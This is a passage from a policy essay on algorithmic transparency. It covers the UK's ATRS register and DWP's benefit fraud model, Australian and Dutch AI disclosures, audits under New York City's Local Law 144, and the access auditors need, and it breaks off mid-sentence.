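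Publication has sped up since. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, which is undated but probably later, found 136 records from 73 public bodies, none of which had published more than six.

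It is hard to tell how complete the register is. The Government Digital Service, which runs it, reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March of that year, not counting their associated agencies. But the departments identified the tools themselves, so any tool they overlooked or judged to be out of scope isn't counted as missing.

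### What a benefit claimant can learn from a record

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, estimates that the model profiled around a million people in one year.

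A claimant waiting for a Universal Credit advance who finds DWP's record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, will learn that a "supervised machine learning classifier" assesses requests before the department pays them. She will also learn that the model is meant to prevent fraud and that the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service is responsible for it. The field for a website with more information contains only "N/A". The record is useful to a claimant who didn't know such a model existed, although "classifier" won't mean much to most claimants.

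A person can't learn from an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) record whether a government model flagged her, because the records describe tools and leave out personal information. To find out, she would have to ask the department for her own data, and she would need to know that a model might have been used in her case.

A claimant whose payment was late could find out somewhat more from other documents. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, on a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, explains that a caseworker reviews the claims the software picks out. In July 2025 the DWP published a separate fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the assessment's finding that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals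 than UK nationals. If the claimant is a foreign national, that could easily be the most important published fact about the model for her, though it wouldn't establish why her payment was late.

### What people wanted to know, and when

Before designing the standard, CDEI had the research company BritainThinks ask members of the public what they would want from it. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes three rounds of online exercises and video discussions, which 32 people completed over about four weeks. Participants considered three uses of algorithms: scoring video interviews for public sector jobs, deciding where to send police officers, and checking parking permits.

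Hardly any participants knew at the start that the public sector used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set school exam grades in 2020. Once they had learned more, they wanted every category of information to be available somewhere, but admitted that they would probably never read it unless something went wrong for them.

When asked what mattered most, 38 per cent of participants chose simple information for individuals about decisions that affect them directly, and 31 per cent chose detailed technical information about such decisions. Only 9 per cent chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. The 32 participants were recruited for variety, so these percentages can't be generalised to the whole population. Some participants also changed their minds later, when they had to design a notice and realised how little of it they would read.

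The participants resolved this by splitting the information into two tiers. Tier one was a short description of the algorithm, its purpose, and how to ask a question, and tier two was everything else. For uses with serious consequences, such as hiring, they wanted the organisation to give tier one to the people affected before or when they encountered the algorithm. They suggested signs, letters and local announcements. Tier two could go on a website for anyone who looked for it.

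The ATRS also has two tiers, and its tier 1 contains much the same information as the participants' tier one, but both of its tiers are on the website. The government adopted the participants' division of the content but didn't require bodies to deliver any of it directly to people. This is a serious omission, because the study had warned that making information available was unlikely to increase public knowledge much, as few people would know to look for it. Five years later, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware of uses of AI that affect them.

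The Government Digital Service evaluated the effect of ATRS records on public trust in March 2026. Its published roadmap describes an analysis of the records themselves to determine how well they increase understanding of, and trust in, the government's tools. No findings appear to be public. Analysing the records could show whether they are clearly written, but finding out whether claimants have seen any would require asking them.

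Trust is also a doubtful measure of success. One participant in the BritainThinks study, called Randeep in the report, rated his trust in the hiring algorithm 2 out of 10 at the start and 1 out of 10 at the end. But he had also become very likely to look up information about such a system, which is a good result for a scheme meant to support scrutiny.

### Australia's statements

Australia started by requiring one statement per agency rather than one record per tool. Since February 2025, most federal departments and agencies have had to publish an "AI transparency statement" on their websites, describing in general terms how they use and manage AI. They must also appoint an official accountable for it. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether a member of the public could find these statements and learn anything from them.

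The researchers began looking for the statements in August 2025, six months after the deadline for publishing them. They found no central collection of statements and no public list of the agencies that had to publish one, so they wrote code to run Google searches across government websites. They then took a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of them to websites, and searched those sites automatically and by hand. The official standard recommends linking to the statement from a site's main menu, but very few statements were linked that way.

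After the researchers published their first results, the Digital Transformation Agency, which is in charge of the policy, sent them its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood that the agency considered all 92 compliant. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014. The researchers could find neither a statement nor a website for it.

With the additions from that list, they had 208 bodies and 110 statements. They found no statement for 100 of the bodies. Many of these were clearly exempt, such as courts and intelligence agencies, or might have been covered by another body's statement. That left 30 that the policy might bind, including the National Disability Insurance Agency and Housing Australia, whose decisions matter a good deal to individuals. The 30 are not a count of violations, because it is uncertain whether the policy applied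 to each of them.

One of the researchers then read all 110 statements. Fourteen bodies reported using no AI, and another five statements didn't make clear whether the body used it. Fourteen statements didn't address human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that were using AI. Eleven didn't mention an accountable official, and seven more mentioned one without giving a role or any contact details.

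Some statements complied with the rules but still failed to inform the public. The official standard requires agencies to classify any use in which the public may interact directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. Nineteen agencies simply denied having any such use, and an assessor with a checklist could have marked all nineteen statements as compliant on this item. The Treasury's denial could mean at least three things: the public never deals with its AI, the AI affects people but not significantly, or it affects them significantly but an official is involved somewhere. Weatherall and colleagues rightly blame the standard for combining separate questions into one.

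Other statements were vague. The Australian Federal Police wrote of "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. IP Australia's statement was much clearer. It explained that the public directly used its fully automated tool for checking trade marks, which is information a trade mark applicant could act on.

Neither the policy nor the standard attaches consequences to non-compliance, and Weatherall and colleagues think a court would be unlikely to enforce them, since courts are reluctant to treat a breach of policy as a breach of law. A revised policy of December 2025 requires agencies to keep an internal register of their more significant uses of AI and to assess the impact of each, but they don't have to describe any of this in their public statements. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy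 law will place many agencies under a statutory duty to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, although few people read them.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, where ministries, municipalities and other public bodies describe individual algorithms in a common format. This avoids two problems found elsewhere, because residents don't have to search hundreds of websites, as they do in Australia, and the register covers local government as well as ministries. Municipalities make many of the decisions that affect people's daily lives, including decisions about welfare. Amsterdam, for example, published a register entry for Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model.

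The Dutch register started without a general legal duty to publish, so a municipality could be using an algorithm that was not listed. As with the British register, residents have no reason to search it unless they already suspect that an algorithm was involved.

### Seeing a system is not the same as governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) is the best-known critique of the idea behind all these registers, which is that people who can see inside a system will understand it and will then be able to hold someone responsible for it. Ananny and Crawford argue that neither step follows.

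A person can read a description of a system, or even its code, without understanding how the system behaves. People often learn how something works by using it and watching what happens, which a written record doesn't allow. Systems also change, so a description may be out of date within months. And an organisation can hide what matters by publishing so much that nobody finds it.

Understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee control over it either. If those in charge can ignore what a disclosure reveals, people may become cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. The BritainThinks participants did not intend to do this unless they had a problem, which is a reasonable choice.

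Their alternative is to look across a system as well as inside it, treating the software as one part of an arrangement that includes people, institutions and rules. For the benefit model, this would mean asking what a caseworker does with a flagged request, how long the claimant waits for an answer, and what happens if she complains, none of which would be clear from even a perfect description of the classifier.

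This critique is a convincing argument against relying on transparency alone, but a weaker one against registers. An outsider who wants to investigate how caseworkers handle flagged requests must first know that a system flags them. The Australian researchers cite Ananny and Crawford but still want more disclosure, arguing that nobody can hold an agency to account for something they don't know it is doing.

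### Readers who act for other people

Defenders of registers usually argue that affected people don't need to read them, as long as someone else does so on their behalf. Some of the BritainThinks participants expected journalists, researchers and charities to do this. There is some evidence that such readers exist. Tesseract Academy combined the British records into a single data set, so anyone can see which bodies publish most and which kinds of tools recur. A project described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* saves and compares successive versions of the Australian statements, which would reveal if an agency quietly dropped a commitment. Both projects help people scrutinise agencies, but neither reports that an agency has changed a decision as a result.

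The history of the benefit model is a better test, because legislators, campaigners and journalists were all interested in it. DWP said in an early parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, that it had no plans to publish details of the model. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* complained that the department later mentioned a fairness analysis in its annual report but did not publish the results. Big Brother Watch went to court for more information and got some. An MP asked about the missing ATRS record in March 2025, and in July the department published its fairness assessment. Journalists then reported the finding about foreign nationals.

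People acting for claimants did get information that claimants could hardly have obtained alone, but it is hard to give the register much credit for this. The pressure began long before there was a record, and the most important disclosure came in a separate document. The register did provide a public commitment that the MP could hold the department to. A question about when the department will publish a record it is required to publish is harder to brush aside than a general request for openness.

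The consequences for claimants were modest. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It also decided to retrain the model, partly because this could reduce some of the disparities, but described retraining as part of normal maintenance. The published summary has no information on whether anyone whose request the model wrongly flagged received an apology or a faster payment.

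Relying on intermediaries also means most tools will get little attention, because only a handful of organisations read the 136 records. Campaign groups choose cases that affect many people or make a strong story, and the benefit model does both. If an obscure document-scanning tool misreads a claimant's handwriting, she may have no one acting for her.

### Fraudsters read registers too

DWP said it withheld its fairness analysis because publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". The ATRS guidance also warns that someone who knows what triggers a fraud warning can change their behaviour to avoid it. The National Audit Office acknowledged that the department had to balance openness against the risk of tipping people off. The BritainThinks participants, who otherwise wanted everything published, accepted that the police might have to withhold some details.

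This worry has some basis, because results broken down by group can help fraudsters even if they reveal nothing about the model's formula. If a fairness analysis showed that the model rarely flagged people over 60, for example, a gang that applied for advances with stolen identities would know to steal them from people over 60.

But the danger varies greatly with the type of information. Fraudsters would gain most from details of the inputs and thresholds. They would gain little from the share of flagged requests that turn out to be genuine, the average delay for people who are flagged, or the procedure for complaining, which are the facts a claimant would most want. The guidance advises departments to be vague about technical design where necessary, but still to describe how the tool fits into the decision. It is firmer on hacking, on the grounds that obscurity is a weak defence and that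 a tool an ATRS record could endanger probably has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway.

DWP eventually published an assessment that included the finding about nationality, so it must have decided that at least this much was safe to disclose. This suggests that its original refusal was too broad.

The weak point of the ATRS exemptions is that a department, unlike a company that claims a trade secret under the GDPR, decides for itself whether they apply, and the policy includes no appeal. An outsider can make a freedom of information request for the missing details and challenge a refusal, but that takes time and some expertise. The guidance also lists public and media attention among the risks a body should consider before publishing, and suggests ways to mitigate it.

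The department could still tell claimants that the model exists. The government already discloses on its website that software assesses requests for advances, so repeating this on the application form, with a contact for questions, would give fraudsters no new information. It would also reach every claimant who asks for an advance.

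## Did New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software inform job applicants?

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before the software assesses them, a notice that the British register lacks. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

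Suppose a woman is considering an office job with a Manhattan insurer that scores applications with an outside vendor's software. If the law works as intended, she learns beforehand that software will score her and what it looks for. She can also look up how people of her sex and race have fared with it before deciding whether to apply.

### Which tools count

The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software meets the "substantially" test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for instance by a recruiter.

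If the insurer gives the score half the weight and an interview the other half, the law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. A competitor that used the same software but gave the score 60 per cent of the weight would need an audit. In the SCHUFA case, a court had to decide how strongly a bank relied on a credit score, but in New York employers judge their own reliance. Wright and colleagues point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging that judgement.

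The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that employers need no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply. People left out of the search results get no notice.

### What the auditor has to calculate

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the software moves forward. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

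An auditor has to calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

When software scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33, but the published audit would still show 1.

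Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. The city didn't even adopt the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators have long used. Under that rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination but not proof, since groups of applicants can differ in their qualifications. DCWP's rule includes an invented example of a compliant audit, for a tool that scores people for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Nothing in Local Law 144 would stop the employer from using that tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, handles complaints under the city's own law.

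Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically reasonable, because a single result can change a small group's ratio substantially. In another of the city's invented examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79, which would have been 0.90 if one more had advanced. But the omissions mean that Native American and Pacific Islander candidates often find no ratio for their group.

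### What a candidate can find out

The employer must give notice at least ten business days before it uses the software on a candidate who lives in the city. The notice must describe the qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. The employer can send it by post or email or put it in the job advertisement, but a general notice on the careers page that doesn't mention the particular job is also enough.

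If a candidate asks in writing, the employer has 30 days to tell her what type of data the software uses, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, unless its website already has this information. The law doesn't entitle her to her score, the reasons for it or the data about her.

An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but under DCWP's rule employers don't have to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates this option when it describes it as a right to "opt out". Wright and colleagues note that a candidate can always opt out by not applying, but that is a poor option for someone who needs a job. The applicant also has no figures on whether the company's human recruiters are fairer than the software.

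The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They also note that the law gives job seekers no right to sue over a missing audit.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

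The students found no audit report for 95 per cent of employers, but their search can't show that these employers were breaking the law. Some may have had lawful reasons for posting nothing. They may not have used such software, may have given it too little weight for the law to apply, or may have emailed their notices to candidates. Others may have been in breach because they hadn't heard of the law, hadn't yet found an auditor, or had commissioned an audit and withheld the results to limit their legal risk. Some may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

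This is a serious flaw in a law meant to inform the public. A candidate who finds no notice on the insurer's website can't tell whether the insurer won't use software to score her, or will use it without telling her.

The reports the students did find looked reassuring. According to Gerchick and colleagues, there were 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of which were above 0.8. But employers who expected bad figures had good reason not to publish them. A fine under Local Law 144 would probably cost less than a discrimination case, and published ratios could help someone bring such a case. The good results may therefore be due more to which employers published than to how hiring software performs in general.

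The students also found the reports and notices hard to find and use, and Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's benefit to ordinary job seekers is limited. But the students were standing in for job seekers, and it remains unknown how many real candidates have read a notice or whether any acted on it.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits if each combination of tool and job type is counted separately. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

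The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the researchers searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some companies erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for software that remains in use.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each had an independent 4 per cent chance of being low, over half of such audits would include a low one. The low ratios all came from comparing races or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men with women overall. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less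 than four-fifths that of a white group. The other 59 per cent showed no clear pattern.

These figures often don't show a candidate how the employer treats its own applicants, because an audit may combine data from several employers that use the same software. Suppose five companies each assess 100 men and 100 women. Four each advance 50 men and 50 women, and the fifth advances 50 men and 25 women. Together they advance 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the combined impact ratio is 0.9. All five could publish that figure, even though the ratio at the fifth company is 0.5.

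The rule lets an employer rely on data combined from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the software before. The companies may have been hiring for different kinds of work. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports about HireVue's assessment software from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. These reports probably drew on the same analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

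About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 per cent used *test data*, which the rule allows when there are too few real records, and the source of the data in the rest was unclear. DCWP's only requirement for test data was an explanation of its source. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be roughly equal for every group, however the software treats real people, so this audit couldn't have detected bias. In another report, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

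In 86 per cent of audits, the researchers also couldn't find the date on which the employer began using the software, although the law requires it, and in 62 per cent they couldn't identify the job. Some selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants printed in the same table. More than half of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the rule's definition because no group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected one. Even a correct table could mislead a candidate. Two of the audited tools checked for things like plagiarism, so "selected" meant flagged by the software, and a high selection rate was unfavourable.

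Some companies still drew bold conclusions from this material. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group.

### Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded

The most common gap was in the data about applicants. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits applicants with missing data outnumbered those with complete data. The rule requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out how much those people could change the results.

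Gerchick and colleagues did so by calculating the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have had. Let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to the group, *s* the number of those the software selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

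A group's selection rate is at its lower limit if the software selected none of the applicants whose demographic group is unknown, and at its upper limit if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 100 applicants are known to be Black women, the software selected 45 of them, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which looks fine. Now suppose there are 60 more applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded:

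| Assumption about the 60 | Selected, out of all Black women | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are Black women | 45 of 100 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All are Black women, and the software selected none | 45 of 160 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| All are Black women, and the software selected all | 105 of 160 | 0.66 | 1.31 |

The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31. The calculation holds every other group's selection rate fixed, so a value above 1 means that Black women would have a higher rate than the group that previously had the highest.

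Across the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower limit under 0.8. The share of ratios that were really that low may be smaller, because the lower limits are based on the assumption that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues consider very unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. They doubted that assumption too, because research on how employers collect such data suggests that people who leave the questions blank are unlikely to have the same mix as people who answer.

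Auditors could narrow the range using the employer's existing records, which should show how many of the 60 people the software selected. Suppose it selected 27. In the worst case for Black women, all 33 rejected people are Black women and none of the selected people are, which gives 45 of 133 selected and an impact ratio of 0.68. In the best case, all 27 selected people are Black women and none of the rejected people are, which gives 72 of 127 and a ratio of 1.13. This range is about 60 per cent as wide as before, but it still includes values below 0.8, so a careful auditor would have to report that the data can't rule out a problem. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the ranges and the results for people whose group is unknown.

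### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but in June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that it had not received a significant number (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

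In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of this work covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review found the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 hotline with test questions and complaints about hiring software. The hotline misrouted 75 per cent of these calls, so they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

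So the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. DCWP's guidance creates another obstacle, because it says a complaint should include the name and type of the software. A candidate whose employer illegally gave no notice is unlikely to know either.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of the results. Although these were only potential violations and one company could have several, the difference is too large to be explained by judgement in close cases. DCWP did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

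The city also chose an odd set of companies to check. Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The city therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had published nothing.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the city rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without requiring a complaint.

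In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. However, it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. This position is hard to defend, because a department that relies mainly on complaints, and whose hotline loses them, won't find evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it exists.

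### What has changed since the Comptroller's report

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to reassess their compliance. By November, the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their AI tools, including those used for employment decisions.

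Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but Levine has said similar things in public. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes a speech in which he emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a further study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees.

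It is unclear how much of this has affected enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's new measures on AI mostly concern personalised prices and customer service chatbots. No fine for a missing bias audit or notice appears to have been made public, and the Comptroller found that the few earlier enforcement actions lacked detail and follow-up. DCWP now has the staff to do more, but there is no published evidence yet that candidates are getting more notices or better audits.

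### What employers and auditors say

Employers have some fair complaints. Most of them rent their software from a vendor, which holds much of the data and knows how the system works, yet the law makes the employer responsible for the audit and places no duties on the vendor. The city chose this partly because it has authority over employers within its borders but not over developers elsewhere. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight recruiters give it, which DLA Piper calls a "highly fact-specific" question. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points to the complexity of complying with rules that vary from place to place. Illinois, for example, has its own notice requirements and has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026.

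Employers that report honestly take a legal risk that others avoid. If an employer publishes an impact ratio of 0.7, a rejected candidate's lawyer can use it against the company, while a competitor that decides its software isn't covered publishes nothing. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish audits under a local law. However, employers also benefit from some of the vagueness they complain about. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of covered tools and helped keep characteristics such as age and disability out of the audits.

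Auditors told researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and DCWP forbids them to fill gaps by guessing people's race or sex from other information. The auditors also worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that bad actors could pick favourable data. Combining employers' data has a legitimate purpose, because a small company may have too few applicants for a meaningful result. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote one of the more detailed accounts of the Comptroller's report, were writing for DCI Consulting Group, one of the busiest auditors under the law. All the identical results that Gerchick and colleagues found came from DCI's audits, as did most of the impact ratios above 1. DCI's reports did describe the method of combining data that sometimes led to those ratios.

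### What stricter enforcement could not fix

Better enforcement would solve some of these problems. DCWP could require employers to add the missing dates, renew their audits and move hidden reports to their careers pages. It could also ask large employers that have published nothing how they use their software.

Other problems came from auditors' choices. The law did not require them to use random scores or to publish an impact ratio of 0.9 without mentioning that it could be 0.56. DCWP describes its calculations as a minimum and says auditors may explain more, so they could have published the ranges under the existing law. They had little reason to, because the employer or vendor that commissions an audit is unlikely to welcome doubts about a good result. This raises the wider question of whether an auditor with such a client can be independent.

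The most important failures are in the law itself. Even if the insurer complies perfectly, the woman who applied will know only that software scored her, roughly what it assessed, and how her group fared in data that may come mostly from other companies. If the insurer rejects her, she won't know her score or whether the software misread her CV. If the audit shows a very low ratio for her group, DCWP can't act on that, because its job is to check that the audit exists. The Commission on Human Rights can act on discrimination, but the law doesn't require anyone to send it the audit.

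Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. This would greatly help researchers and regulators. To deal with null compliance, the city should also require employers who consider their software exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Candidates could then distinguish employers that don't use such software from those that use it but claim an exemption.

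Candidates would also need information about their own applications. Two job applicants are suing the company Eightfold to find out how it scored them. An auditor published bias audits of Eightfold's matching software in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that the software had passed, although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Even if the data had been complete, neither plaintiff could have learned from those audits what score she received or what information it was based on.

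## What must an auditor be able to see, and who checks the auditor?

Auditors in New York had trouble getting the data they needed, and without enough data even an honest auditor can miss faults. The employers and vendors they audited were also their clients, which can give auditors a business reason to play down the faults they do find.

### Queries, internals and records

Diakopoulos draws on a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues to distinguish several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Diakopoulos considers this the minimum for an audit. *White-box* access adds the model's internals, such as its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), source code and training procedure. *Outside-the-box* access covers the surrounding system, including the training data. For the bank's loan software, it would also cover logs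 and governance documents.

The woman whom the bank refused scored 42 points when she needed 50, and she suspects that the two missed payments on her file belong to somebody else. Each kind of access would settle a different part of her case:

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Her application scores 42, and would score 62 without the missed payments | Whether the bank used this version on the day it refused her, and whether the missed payments are hers |
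| The model's internals | How the score depends on each fact, including rules that few test applications would trigger | Whether those rules predict repayment, and what the clerk did with the score |
| Training data, logs and governance papers | Which data and version the bank used, where the missed payments came from, and how often clerks overrule the score | How the software would treat someone unlike anyone in the records |

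Queries are good at showing that the software treats two similar applicants differently, but they can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a hidden rule affects one applicant in 1,000. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never triggering it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 applications, and the auditor still has to notice the odd result. A developer could also connect the auditor to a different version of the software from the one its customers use.

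An auditor can find such faults more easily with access to the model's internals. Even with a neural network, having the parameters lets the auditor search for inputs that change the score sharply instead of guessing at them. Diakopoulos gives an example from language models, where an auditor needs the parameters to check whether further training would undo a model's safeguards.

For a single harmful decision, the records usually matter most. Perfect knowledge of the formula wouldn't reveal that a credit agency had mixed up two customers. But the bank may not have all the records. Diakopoulos points out that deployers often rely on other companies' models, so an auditor may need access from both the bank, which would know what the clerk did, and the software company, which would know why time at an address counts.

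Outside auditors can examine a system before its launch only if the company invites them or the law requires it. After launch, they can also collect data from people who have used the system, which Diakopoulos rates above data from simulated users. For instance, a consumer group wouldn't need a bank's permission to ask 500 refused applicants for their letters and credit files. The group would learn a lot about how the bank explains refusals, but little about the applicants it accepted.

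### Why companies keep auditors out

The UK government's roadmap for third-party assurance lists several reasons companies withhold information. They worry about commercial confidentiality, particularly for training data. They also fear handing over more than the auditor needs and creating security or privacy risks. Some put commercial delivery first or don't realise that their systems pose risks, and others never kept the relevant records in a usable form.

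Privacy is a good reason to control how the auditor uses the loan software's data, which includes the debts of thousands of other customers. One technical remedy is to let the auditor run tests in a secure environment without taking a copy of the data away. The roadmap cites a pilot of such "secure enclaves" by the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

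The roadmap also proposes standards for access and government-backed guidelines on what companies should share. Guidelines would help a willing company that doesn't know what an auditor needs, but getting cooperation from a company that prefers not to spend its engineers' time on an audit would take a contract or a law. Under the GDPR, a court or data protection authority can overrule a company that claims trade secrecy against an individual, but an auditor working under a private contract has no comparable body to appeal to.

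### Verifying a decision without seeing the model

Sometimes an organisation has a reason to keep its model secret from the people it assesses. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to score research proposals before a human panel decides. If applicants knew the scoring rubric and the model's tendencies, they could tailor their proposals to it. But a rejected researcher needs some assurance that the agency used the rubric it had approved and didn't alter her score.

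The proposal relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. The processor can sign a statement of what software the area loaded, which is called *remote attestation*. The proposal also uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

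The process would work as follows:

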